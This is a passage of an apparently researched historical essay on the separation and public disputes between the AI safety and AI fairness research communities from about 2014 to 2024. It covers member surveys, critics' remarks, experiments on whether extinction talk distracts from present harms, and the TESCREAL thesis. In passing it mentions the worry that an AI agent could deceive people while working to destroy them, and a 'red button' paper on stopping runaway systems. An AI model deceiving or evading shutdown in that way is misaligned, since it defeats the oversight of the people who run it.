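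Zhang and colleagues' survey also offers a way to check whether a mostly male field cared more about safety than fairness. Respondents rated, from 0 to 3, how important it was for companies and governments to manage various problems over the next ten years.

| Problem | Average rating by researchers |
|---|---|
| Bias in criminal justice | 2.59 |
| Critical failures, such as a power outage lasting several days | 2.57 |
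| Making AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values | 2.35 |
| Bias in hiring | 2.18 |

Each community has one problem near the top of the ratings and one lower down, so the field had no clear favourite. None of the four items mentions human extinction, and one that did would probably have divided people more. Men's ratings were about 0.28 points lower than those of women and others, but the researchers calculated this gap across all problems together, so it can't show whether women put fairness further ahead of safety than men did.

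The averages also can't show whether the same people cared about both kinds of problem. Each respondent rated only five of 13 problems, chosen at random, so only about one in eight, or roughly 55 of the 430 people who answered these questions, would have seen both criminal justice bias and critical failures. The study had ties to both communities, since the ethics fund and Open Philanthropy both funded it.

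### What people had studied

The communities differed more clearly in training than in voting, although both were mainly technical. Three quarters of Laufer and colleagues' respondents said they had expertise in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and computer science and mathematics were the most common subjects among effective altruists in both 2017 and 2019.

The two communities differed in the other disciplines their members came from. Among effective altruists, philosophy and economics ranked high. Gertsch and Barnett's list of subjects for 2017 has no separate entry for law. At FAccT, 39 per cent of respondents said they had expertise in the humanities, social sciences or arts, and Laufer and colleagues classified about 10 per cent of the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021 as being on law.

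Training affects what people accept as a good answer, so two people who vote for the same candidate might still disagree about whether a system is acceptable. Suppose one hiring tool wrongly rejects 50 people in each of two equally large groups, and another wrongly rejects 20 people in one group and 70 in the other. Someone who adds up the harm will prefer the second tool, because it makes 90 mistakes instead of 100. A discrimination lawyer will ask whether the 70 have a claim and whether the employer can justify the difference.

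In 2014, 69 per cent of effective altruists identified with consequentialism, the view that actions are right or wrong because of their results, and by 2019 the figure was 81 per cent. There is no matching figure for fairness researchers. But such wide agreement on a moral theory is more distinctive of effective altruism than its left-leaning politics, and consequentialism leads fairly directly to Karnofsky's case for addressing rare but enormous risks.

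Differences in discipline explain the distance between safety researchers and lawyers or sociologists quite well. They are a much weaker explanation for the computer scientists on each side, who could read each other's papers but mostly didn't collaborate. The problems those computer scientists chose and the people they already knew probably mattered more.

### Did composition cause the distance?

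The safety community's membership took shape before the fairness community existed. People joined largely through contacts and websites that already existed. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31 per cent had first heard of the movement through LessWrong and another 15 per cent through a friend. The LessWrong figure may be too high, because the organisers advertised the survey there and not on the websites of some other groups. But 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, had also found in its own survey that LessWrong was one of the largest sources.

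Recruitment of this kind preserves a group's make-up even if nobody wants it to. If each member of a community of 80 men and 20 women brings in one new person, and men and women alike choose someone of their own gender four times out of five, the newcomers will be 68 men and 32 women. The enlarged community will be 74 per cent male, and 69 per cent male after another doubling. The imbalance shrinks slowly, so the early members' acquaintances influence the group's make-up for years.

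The 2019 survey suggests that such networks also influenced what people cared about. In simple comparisons, men gave AI risk higher priority than women did. But Rethink Charity found that LessWrong membership had one of the strongest links to prioritising AI, even after allowing for gender, politics and other characteristics. Members had 2.5 times the odds of making AI a top priority. If 20 per cent of non-members did so, about 38 per cent of otherwise similar members would. People may have joined LessWrong because they already worried about AI, so this doesn't prove that the forum persuaded them. The models also explained only 2 to 11 per cent of the variation in people's priorities.

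Differences in who belonged to each community could have helped keep the two apart. A fairness researcher reading a list of safety speakers might reasonably have wondered whether any of them had thought about people like the defendants in the COMPAS case. O'Neil and Crawford both treated the safety community's make-up as a reason to doubt its priorities. Such doubt is close to a reason for keeping away, but neither of them avoided the subject entirely, and Crawford went to Asilomar a few months after her remark about the group's make-up.

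## Public hostility before 2020

Remarks like Crawford's and O'Neil's are the main support for the last of the seven explanations, that the two communities disliked each other. How much they support it depends on what the critics were attacking. Saying that superintelligence is centuries away is an attack on an idea, while saying that only rich people fear it is an attack on a group. Attacks on a group can put people off too, but a personal quarrel between two people would be much stronger evidence of antagonism.

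### What the critics said, 2015 to 2017

The best-known dismissal of AI safety work came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. In an interview shared on Robohub in February 2015, he compared work on evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars (Siegel, 2015; now on Jezebel as *The case against killer robots*). He said either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he didn't yet know how to "productively work on that". Karnofsky had much the same doubt about tractability before deciding to fund AI safety. Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reports that he didn't mind other people forming committees on the subject, as long as he didn't have to sit on one.

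The sharpest statement from the fairness side came that summer, in Crawford's New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (2016). It appeared on 26 June, the day before the White House workshop on safety and control began in Pittsburgh. Crawford named Musk and Bostrom, and wrote that warnings like theirs had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". She called this hand-wringing "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", by which she meant sexism, racism and other discrimination built into software. She added, in a closing passage that the blog Boing Boing reprinted, that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men". She wrote that the biggest threat to them was perhaps an "artificially intelligent apex predator", while people who already faced bias had threats to deal with now.

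Crawford made two claims. The first is that worry about superintelligence takes something away from work on discrimination, which evidence could confirm or refute. The second is that comfortable people fear superintelligence because they have little else to fear. Even if true, this wouldn't make them wrong, though it might help explain why the subject attracted so much money. The second claim also fits Musk much better than the effective altruists of the 2014 survey, most of whom were young and not at all rich. Crawford seems to have had the donors in mind, since in her tweet about the article (preserved as a retweet in *Tweet from pennmkse*) she promised to explain why "billionaires" feared such a predator.

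Next came an article in MIT Technology Review by Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, which *The Fearless Side of the Great Debate* (2017) dates to 20 September 2016. Etzioni had asked Fellows of the professional society AAAI when they expected superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 people replied, 41 per cent of those asked. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose "never". Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

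Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointing out that the survey hadn't asked about threats. Russell was worried, yet he had answered "more than 25 years". They thought Etzioni could just as well have announced that 75 per cent of experts considered superintelligence inevitable.

They also accused Etzioni of attacking Bostrom personally. Etzioni had quoted an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. On 2 November he apologised in print for the quotation and wrote that Bostrom had graciously accepted an earlier apology by email. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute called the response constructive, and the dispute ended six weeks after it began.

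In October, Crawford returned to the subject with Ryan Calo. According to the line above their *Nature* article, *There is a blind spot in AI research*, fears about the future are "distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". The article is milder. Crawford and Calo had helped to organise that year's White House workshops, where they noticed a blind spot: there was no agreed method for assessing how AI affects people over time in places like hospitals and courts. They complained that hypothetical cases, including superintelligence and the "trolley problem", had dominated public debate. In the trolley problem, a thought experiment from 1967 that commentators had since applied to driverless cars, a person can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five workers to a track with one. Crawford and Calo still called thought experiments valuable, though insufficient. They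 didn't attribute worry about superintelligence to anyone's race or wealth.

One of their examples was software that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It advised doctors to send people with asthma home, although asthma put them at high risk. The software had learned from records of people who had needed further care, and asthma patients rarely appeared in those records because the hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care. Somebody had to know the hospital's rules to find the mistake. Safety researchers were very unlikely to take offence at this example.

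Another passage might have pleased a safety researcher less. Crawford and Calo cited a technical paper by Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute, and Laurent Orseau, of Google's DeepMind, about a "red button" for stopping a system that seems to be getting out of control. They presented it as Google's proposal, next to the company's fix for its photo app, in a paragraph about the basic steps companies take to avoid scrutiny. So they had come across the safety community's technical work but described it as corporate compliance.

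*Superintelligence* (2016), published on the site Idle Words, is the text of a much ruder talk that the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb on 29 October. He began with arguments against the idea that superintelligence is a threat. One was that being far cleverer than another creature doesn't guarantee control over it, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. He then said that if people in robes came to the door with an unanswerable case that a UFO was coming, their robes would be reason enough to ignore them. He thought people worried about superintelligence deserved similar suspicion. He called their belief a religion and accused powerful figures in Silicon Valley, above all Sam Altman, of behaving like the machines they feared. He ended by saying that the people who ran a new system of surveillance and social control were "distracted by a crazy idea".

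Cegłowski described himself as someone who couldn't check the reasoning and had been fooled before, and it is reasonable for such a person to judge an argument by the people who make it. But his opening example shows the weakness of this method. In 1945 physicists seriously asked whether an atomic test could set fire to the atmosphere. Most outsiders would have thought the question mad, yet Cegłowski called it a legitimate concern, and the physicists settled it by calculation.

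In July 2017 Musk and Mark Zuckerberg argued about AI on social media. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos sided with Zuckerberg and told Wired, speaking of Musk, "Many of us have tried to educate him".

O'Neil's "Know Thy Futurist" followed that autumn, on 4 October according to mathbabe's *Essays* (2017), a post on O'Neil's blog. Its method was partly Cegłowski's. In an excerpt in e-flux conversations' *Know Thy Futurist*, O'Neil promises that sorting futurists will show what they value, who their audiences are and "what product they are peddling". Her one argument about outcomes was that, for the average person, a singularity would be no different from a world where automated decisions already and secretly push people to the "loser" side. This is plainly false as a claim about human extinction, but it shows how little the distant scenario mattered to someone who studied hiring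 tests and credit scores.

### Who the critics were

| Date | Critic | Part of the fairness community? | What the critic attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Ng | No, an AI researcher | The idea |
| June 2016 | Crawford | Yes | The idea, and the social position of people who held it |
| September 2016 | Etzioni | No, an AI researcher | The idea, with a borrowed insult to Bostrom |
| October 2016 | Crawford and Calo | Crawford yes; Calo worked with both sides | The idea's place in public debate |
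| October 2016 | Cegłowski | No, a web developer | The idea and the group |
| July 2017 | Domingos | No, an AI researcher | Musk's grasp of the subject |
| October 2017 | O'Neil | Yes, a speaker at the first FAT/ML workshop | Mainly the group |

More than half of these critics came from outside the fairness community, and they weren't necessarily its allies. For example, Crawford and Calo quoted Domingos's line that the real problem is that computers are too stupid and have already taken over the world, but *The Fearless Side of the Great Debate* describes him as sceptical of AI ethics in general. A safety researcher who felt under attack in 2016 would have heard most of the criticism from computer scientists, which fits Baum's picture of a faction that included much of the field.

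Krakovna (2018) confirms this as a safety researcher in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*. By January 2018 the complaint was common enough to have a standard form. She often heard, in the machine-learning community and in media articles, that superintelligence was a distraction from "the *real* problem X", where X could be algorithmic bias, but also unemployment, interpretability or data privacy.

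Still, the fairness community's criticism was more personal than Ng's. Crawford and O'Neil both criticized the kind of people who held the idea as well as the idea itself, and they were prominent enough for newcomers to adopt their tone.

### What safety supporters said in return

Comparable attacks on bias research from the safety side are hard to find. The rudest early comments were about Etzioni. In 2014 he published an article arguing that AI would empower people, not exterminate them, and LessWrong readers discussed it in the thread *[link] Etzioni*. One commenter decided that "it must be motivated cognition", because no smart person could miss something so large. Another pointed out that Etzioni had co-written a widely read paper on long-term AI safety in 1994, but neither comment was about discrimination.

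In *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, published on MIRI's website, Gray (2017) replied to Cegłowski's talk point by point, following its order, and was more polite than Cegłowski had been.

The angriest reply was Scott Alexander's to O'Neil's Boston Review essay. Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, compared the essay to a religious hate tract, said it filled him with "a sort of profound disgust", and accused O'Neil of treating futurism as a contest over which sort of people were the right sort. He also pointed out that all five technologies O'Neil thought worth worrying about were forms of algorithmic bias, and asked whether that was the only future technology people were allowed to care about. This is probably as close as a well-known safety sympathiser came to belittling bias research in public. But Alexander was objecting to bias being the only permitted worry, and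 wrote in the same post that some people should obviously work on near-term problems while others prepare for long-term ones. He compared the two groups to climate scientists who study hurricanes and those who study the flooding of whole cities, whom nobody would expect to be enemies.

The post cites the Asilomar conference as proof of good relations, where it says everyone signed principles urging more work on problems like algorithmic bias. This overstates the principles, which don't name discrimination. A fairness researcher who looked them up might have concluded that the friendliness was sincere but came with little attention to their field.

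Slights more often came from inattention than from open hostility. Karnofsky's 2016 case for funding AI safety, for instance, never mentioned discrimination. Someone who had spent that year studying COMPAS could find this omission more insulting than an angry blog post, but it wasn't hostile, and Karnofsky probably did not realize anyone would take it that way.

The two groups' different goals also explain the difference in tone. Safety supporters were trying to persuade computer scientists that they weren't cranks, and starting a dispute over racial bias would not have helped. Fairness researchers were competing for attention with stories about killer robots, which were already popular with newspapers, so they had a reason to mention those stories, if only to direct readers to other problems.

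### Quarrels between individuals

There seems to be no documented personal quarrel between leading figures of the two communities before 2020. Etzioni and Bostrom came closest, but Etzioni was not a fairness researcher. Musk and Zuckerberg argued in public, but Musk was a donor and Zuckerberg was the head of a technology company. Alexander's post about O'Neil refers to her only as "the author".

There is better evidence that people in the two communities got along. Crawford named Musk and Bostrom in June 2016, and six months later she attended the Asilomar conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had helped to fund. In October, Baum (2016) quoted Crawford's charge of distraction, then listed the automation of race and gender bias among the problems that AI policy should tackle alongside superintelligence. The Seattle radio station KUOW later interviewed Etzioni and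 Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, for the same programme. They agreed that *The Terminator* was a bad guide to the future and that people should think more about what they want from AI.

This evidence comes only from the public record, and people rarely publish their dislikes. Private messages, informal conversations and referees' reports are not available. Much of the argument also took place on Twitter, where users delete posts and close accounts. Crawford's tweet about billionaires is easy to find today only because a University of Pennsylvania page kept a copy. Some leading people may well have loathed each other by 2017 without saying so in print.

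The dates are a bigger problem for this explanation than the gaps in the record, because the harsh remarks came too late to have caused the initial separation. When Crawford's article appeared, MIRI was nearly 16 years old and FAT/ML had been running for 18 months. Ng's remark was earlier, but it still came two months after the first FAT/ML workshop, and Ng belonged to neither group.

Public insults could have helped keep the two communities apart. A doctoral student who read in 2016 that worry about superintelligence was a rich man's hobby might have decided not to work on it, and nobody would have recorded the decision. But if the hostility had had a strong effect, contact between the communities should have fallen after the summer of 2016. Instead it rose a little, with Asilomar in 2017, the first AIES conference in 2018 and Milli's paper with Hardt and Dragan in 2019. That doesn't rule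 out an effect, since contact might have risen faster without the insults.

### Was it a distraction?

The charge of distraction has outlasted most of the insults. Krakovna responded to it in 2018 by asking what the two kinds of work might be competing for. She first considered media attention, and noted that the media had abundant interest in AI. If newspapers print a fixed ten articles about AI a month and six are about superintelligence, at most four can be about discrimination. But if interest in superintelligence leads editors to print twenty, discrimination may get more coverage than before. In 2016 neither side had the figures to show which of these had happened.

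The most direct experiments came much later. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first (February 2024) and third (June 2024) used American participants, and the second (May 2024) split its sample evenly between the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all about either existential risk, immediate harms such as bias, or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, and how much impact they would have.

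If headlines about existential risk distract people from immediate harms, people who read them should rate those harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the differences. An adjusted P value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

| Study | Participants | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
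|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2 | 3,000 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 3,000 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 4,800 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 4,800 | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 4,800 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4,800 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction from what the distraction charge predicts. The exception, the drop in perceived impact in the second study, narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. The headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but participants in every group of the third study still considered immediate harms more likely. Hoes and Gilardi describe the effects on immediate harms as mixed and find no consistent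 evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that talk about long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

This is good evidence of how a few headlines affected newspaper readers in 2024. Hoes and Gilardi trace the charge of distraction back to Crawford and Calo, but Crawford and Calo were worried about research. They wanted governments, foundations and companies to invest much more in studying AI's social effects, and the line above their article was about distracted researchers. A foundation can't give the same $10 million to two fields, and a doctoral student can't write two dissertations, whereas a survey participant can give every harm a ten. The first two studies also asked for rankings, which do force a choice, but the published test of distraction uses the ratings.

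The control group also weakens the comparison. Its members saw no headlines, so the experiments measure the effect of adding a story about extinction to what people read. In a newspaper, that story may replace an article on biased sentencing, leaving readers uninformed about the problem rather than distracted from it. By 2024 most people had heard something about AI and bias, but in June 2016 ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS was only a month old, and many readers would have had no existing concern about AI bias for the headlines to leave unchanged.

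For 2016, the grants and press coverage are better evidence than the experiments. Crawford's complaint about attention was probably fair when she made it, since Parson and colleagues, who worked outside the safety institutes, also thought that existential risk had dominated popular coverage. Her point about money is harder to defend. Safety had the larger announced gifts in mid-2016, but no known donor took money from fairness research to fund safety, and Hoffman, an early funder of OpenAI, soon also gave to the ethics fund.

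## What participants and critics have said since 2020

In 2016 Crawford complained that fear of superintelligence distracts from real harm, and this complaint became much more common after 2020. It came with explanations of why the two communities had never got on, mostly from people who had just watched or taken part in a public fight.

### The disputes of 2020 to 2023

The first dispute, which had little to do with AI safety, was over a paper about large language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left the company in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

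"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors, came out at FAccT in March 2021. It argued that large language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from their training text and write fluently without understanding. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, it also warned that systems built to mimic people convincingly "bring risk of extreme harms". A safety researcher could have given the same warning, but the parrot metaphor got more attention. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why No One Wants AI Ethics Anymore* calls it the most famous of the ethicists' "ridiculing metaphors" and complains that outsiders now dismiss the ethicists' valid arguments too.

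Effective altruist funding grew quickly in the same years, partly through the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, and many people first heard of effective altruism through the scandal that followed. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe the "deeply-felt criticism" it drew from other researchers working on AI's harms who thought it overlooked the damage already being done. The letter had cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support, but that paper's authors publicly rejected the letter. That June an editorial in *Nature* urged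 people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Crawford and Calo had made a milder version of the complaint in the same journal in 2016.

By then jobs and public money were at stake. Lazar and Nelson (2023) wrote in *AI safety on whose terms?* that large companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with current systems. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large models. A fairness researcher who saw this in 2023 might easily remember the whole previous decade as a contest for resources, although no donor is known to have moved money from fairness to safety before 2020.

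### Two camps that dislike each other

The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote about the two camps in Vox in August 2022, before the FTX collapse and the pause letter. Piper often covered effective altruism and took AI risk seriously. She described alignment as the problem of AI bias on a terrifying scale, because in both cases people hand decisions to systems they can't fully understand or audit. She thought the battle between the camps was unnecessary, and pointed out that climate researchers who study present heat waves don't usually condemn colleagues who study the worst cases.

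Scott Alexander had made almost the same comparison in his 2017 reply to O'Neil, so the hope for peace that Piper expressed was older than the worst fights. Her article is good evidence that the dislike was obvious to a well-informed journalist by mid-2022, but not of when it began. Baum had already called a similar but wider debate "sometimes bitter" in 2017.

Scott Aaronson, an expert on quantum computing, had taken a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI. In a lecture that November, recounted in Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he said that until a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonymous. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", like the rival liberation fronts in a Monty Python film.

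Aaronson's old mistake is more informative about the period before 2020 than his joke. As a prominent computer scientist with a widely read blog, he would probably have noticed a loud, general feud. But he had also missed the separation, which certainly existed, so he may not have been paying attention. Häggström, a mathematician who had been interested in AI's effects on society for 10 to 15 years, also writes that the distinction came clearly into focus for him only "more recently".

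The joke doesn't fit the period before 2020 well. The film's fronts want the same thing and hate each other over trifles, but Barocas and Selbst were studying employment law and MIRI was studying superintelligence.

When Aaronson joined AI safety, the field looked much more like ethics than it had in 2016. In *Reform AI Alignment*, a blog post from the same month, he divided it into an "Orthodox" branch around Yudkowsky and MIRI and his own "Reform" branch. The Orthodox worried mainly about an AI agent that deceives people while working to destroy them, and had limited interest in existing systems. Reformers studied existing systems for evidence of which ideas worked, and they worried at least as much about people misusing AI. Daniel Kokotajlo defended the Orthodox side in the comments, saying that four of the post's eight contrasts were unfair.

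In a comment, Aaronson pointed out that OpenAI's text and image generators had needed a safety team before release, partly to stop them producing racist abuse. Someone who met safety staff doing that work could reasonably have thought that AI safety and AI fairness were the same field. That mistake would have been much less understandable in 2016, when Amodei and his colleagues were writing about an imaginary cleaning robot.

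### Gebru on influence and avoidance

In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, published a month after FTX collapsed, Gebru (2022) blamed effective altruism for much of what was wrong in AI research. Gebru, who had by then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), wrote that she had seen this "overwhelmingly white male group" gain alarming influence during her two decades in Silicon Valley. She said its ideology now drove the field's agenda and created a race to spread harmful systems.

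The movement's own surveys from before 2020 largely support her description of the membership, and Crawford had raised the same issue in 2016. Her claim about influence fits 2022 much better than the years before 2020. According to grant records, the gifts announced to each field by the end of 2017 were similar in size, apart from the one to OpenAI. The OpenAI grant does support her in one respect, because it was safety money for a laboratory that mainly wanted to advance AI.

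In a 2023 conversation with the philosopher Émile Torres, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalled first hearing of effective altruism more than ten years earlier and disliking it at once. Using data to decide where to give struck her as abstract and remote from the people around her. Later, somebody told her about an effective altruist conference where Peter Thiel had said that people should work on AI to save the world. This person explained that even a minuscule chance of extinction would outweigh everything else because so many people might live in the future. Gebru thought this was ridiculous.

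But she said these people were "fringe" then, and that many researchers laughed at Musk's warnings about AI. It was "the kind of thing where you could avoid them". She said they had moved to the front of AI funding only in the last few years and could no longer be avoided. She gave Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021, as an example.

This is probably the most useful of the later recollections. Gebru was describing her own experience, and she distinguished the earlier period from the later one even though a story of constant domination would have suited her argument better. Her account is consistent with Nilsson's remark about respectability and Krueger's description of the field as "very fringe". It also suggests a kind of dislike that would not appear in published sources, since people who find an idea ridiculous and stay away have no reason to write about it. But it is one person's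 memory, from after a painful dispute with Google.

There is less evidence that people argued from tiny probabilities. Someone may well have done so in conversation, but Karnofsky's published case in 2016 did not rely on them.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres developed a broader explanation in "The TESCREAL Bundle", a paper published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Torres had once belonged to the movement they criticised. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements:

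- transhumanism
- Extropianism, an organised form of transhumanism from the early 1990s
- singularitarianism, which expects machines to improve themselves until they far surpass people
- cosmism, which wants to colonise and re-engineer the universe
- Rationalism, the community around LessWrong
- effective altruism
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future

The historical argument starts with the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to change human populations by controlling who had children. According to Torres, some of them came to think that people might surpass humanity, not just improve it, and this idea became transhumanism. Genetic engineering and AI later offered new ways to pursue it. Torres links the seven movements through people they shared. Bostrom, for instance, took part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism and led an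 institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* concludes that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) has its roots in eugenics, and that discriminatory attitudes from that tradition survive in the movement behind AGI. The paper also argues that members of this movement use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that nobody can properly test a system whose uses are undefined. An auditor can check whether hospital software selects the sickest patients, but can't write a complete list of tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Jaiswal (2025) puts this argument first in a summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. It doesn't depend on eugenics, and many safety researchers would find it familiar.

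Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts part of the historical argument. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that AI will largely decide the future and that human minds aren't unique. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat these background assumptions as a creed, since an effective altruist can worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Brennan also thinks the dispute is more about facts than philosophy, because anyone who expects AI to threaten everyone within 30 years has reason to worry without caring about the distant future.

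For the years before 2020, the parts of the thesis have quite different support.

| Claim | Evidence from before 2020 |
|---|---|
| Early AI safety grew partly out of transhumanism | Good. Bostrom co-founded a transhumanist association in 1998, and the Singularity Institute set out to build a self-improving AI. |
| The movements share one ideology | Weak. In 2019 more effective altruists named global poverty or climate change as a top priority than named AI. |
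| This ideology made safety researchers ignore discrimination | Mixed. The Puerto Rico agenda left it out, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cited fairness research and called the subject urgent. |
| Fairness researchers kept away because of links to eugenics | No known example. Crawford and O'Neil objected to the group's wealth, race and gender. |

Gebru's recollections count against the last claim. She told Truthdig that she hadn't known what cosmism was until she and Torres were working on the paper, and that she was surprised by how direct the link to eugenics was. She discovered this connection after 2020, so it can't have been her reason for avoiding anyone in 2015.

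Torres and Gebru also seem to disagree about when the movement became powerful. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, says it has been enormously influential in Silicon Valley since about 2015, the year of Musk's gift and OpenAI's founding. Gebru remembers it as a fringe she could still ignore for some time after that. Both could be right if the ideas reached rich founders several years before they affected most researchers' working lives.

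The thesis becomes less convincing when its supporters use it to classify individuals. In May 2023, according to People of Color in Tech (2023), Gebru wrote that Yoshua Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle, because he had written about "rogue AI" and cited people like Bostrom. But Bengio was one of the founders of deep learning and had made his career in mainstream computer science, and people can accept an argument without sharing the intellectual background of whoever first made it.

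*Whose Safety?* (2026) still relies on the thesis. It argues that a field so connected to eugenics predictably doesn't see discrimination or any other harm to society as "catastrophic enough to address". This overstates the history, since Open Philanthropy awarded fellowships in 2019 to Adebayo and Liu, who worked on bias and on the social effects of machine learning. The criticism may be fairer to make of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish today, which the paper also discusses.

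Häggström dismisses the search for old connections as "grievance archaeology". He also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Geoffrey Hinton's view that extinction is a more serious threat than bias but omitting the end of the sentence, where Hinton says bias needs urgent attention. But he concedes that the heads of leading laboratories sign warnings about AI and then race to build it. He recalls that talk of slowing AI down was more or less taboo among safety researchers until about 2022, because they feared looking like Luddites.

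That memory fits the earlier record. In 2017 Open Philanthropy took a seat on OpenAI's board instead of opposing what the laboratory was building. A fairness researcher could reasonably have concluded that safety advocates sided with the companies, though Crawford and Hardt also worked for large technology companies at the time.

### Bender's objection to "schism"

Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, was as hostile to talk of existential risk as Gebru was. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender (2023) called for science that investigates real harms. A month earlier, in a July 2023 post called "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical", she argued that the two groups could not have had a schism because they had never been one group.

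Bender wrote in the middle of the dispute, but her argument doesn't depend on anyone's memory because public dates support it. The two communities' first organisations began 14 years apart with hardly any early participants in common, and no known document from the time describes someone leaving a shared movement.

The evidence that the two communities were once united is weak. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces both fields back to the ethics of technology, social studies of science and safety engineering, but such distant shared origins don't show that they were ever one community. It also traces AI safety more directly to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The word "ethics" once covered both subjects, and a workshop on AI and ethics accepted MIRI's paper on corrigibility in 2015, but this shows only a shared label and one shared venue. Roytburg and Miller write of a "growing *schism*", but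 they also describe two separate intellectual traditions, and their network study begins in 2020, too late to show any earlier unity.

Bender's argument implies that the two sides were never united, so the question "why did they split?" has a false premise. The argument also undermines some of the appeals for them to reunite.

By 2019, some members of the two communities had attended the same conferences and even worked for the same employers. The communities' separate origins explain why these people had no history together, but not why so few of them began to work together once they had met.

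The fairness community shows that different intellectual origins are not enough to keep people apart. Its lawyers and computer scientists came from different traditions and training, yet they were running a conference together within four years of their first workshop. Hardt's training was much closer to Amodei's than to Selbst's.

But lawyers and computer scientists had a stronger reason to cooperate. Someone who wants to know whether a hiring model breaks the law has to understand both the model and the law. Fairness and safety researchers seldom needed each other's expertise.

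It was reasonable to expect more papers that combined fairness and safety research. *Concrete Problems* had predicted a "fruitful intersection" with fairness and other neighbouring subjects, and Milli's paper with Hardt and Dragan shows that such work was possible. A defender of Bender could add that most fields never join, and that nobody thinks to ask why fairness researchers didn't merge with cryptographers. This is a good reply, but only to people who expected the two fields to merge.

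Bender also made a social argument. Bristow and colleagues quote her remark that elites are unlikely to suffer harm from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first". Crawford had said much the same about affluent white men in 2016, so the argument was already being made before 2020, though that doesn't make it correct.

### Whether there were two sides at all

Bristow and colleagues first published their paper in December 2023 and revised it the next year. To calm the dispute, they argue that the contrast between "Ethics" and "Alignment" is a stereotype. People disagree about many separate questions, such as whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether companies should release their models openly, and how much control individuals should have. Two camps with fixed opinions represent only two of the eight possible combinations of answers to three yes-or-no questions. Fewer members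 of each side can then tell their friends that the other side has a point.

This is a sound objection to treating everyone's views as a package. It is a weaker objection to the claim that there were two communities, because people with mixed opinions can still attend only one group's meetings. The conference version by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas calls the communities "overlapping". Their interests overlapped before 2020, but only a few researchers, such as Weller and Liang, are known to have worked in both.

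Bristow and colleagues say that the tensions had existed "for several years". They cite Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who in 2019 described the communities as more separate than hostile. Bristow and colleagues also observe that the groups came from different disciplines and had often "not substantively interacted", which made animosity more likely. In this account, separation caused some of the hostility. This fits the dates better than the reverse, because the communities were already separate before Crawford or O'Neil criticised anyone.

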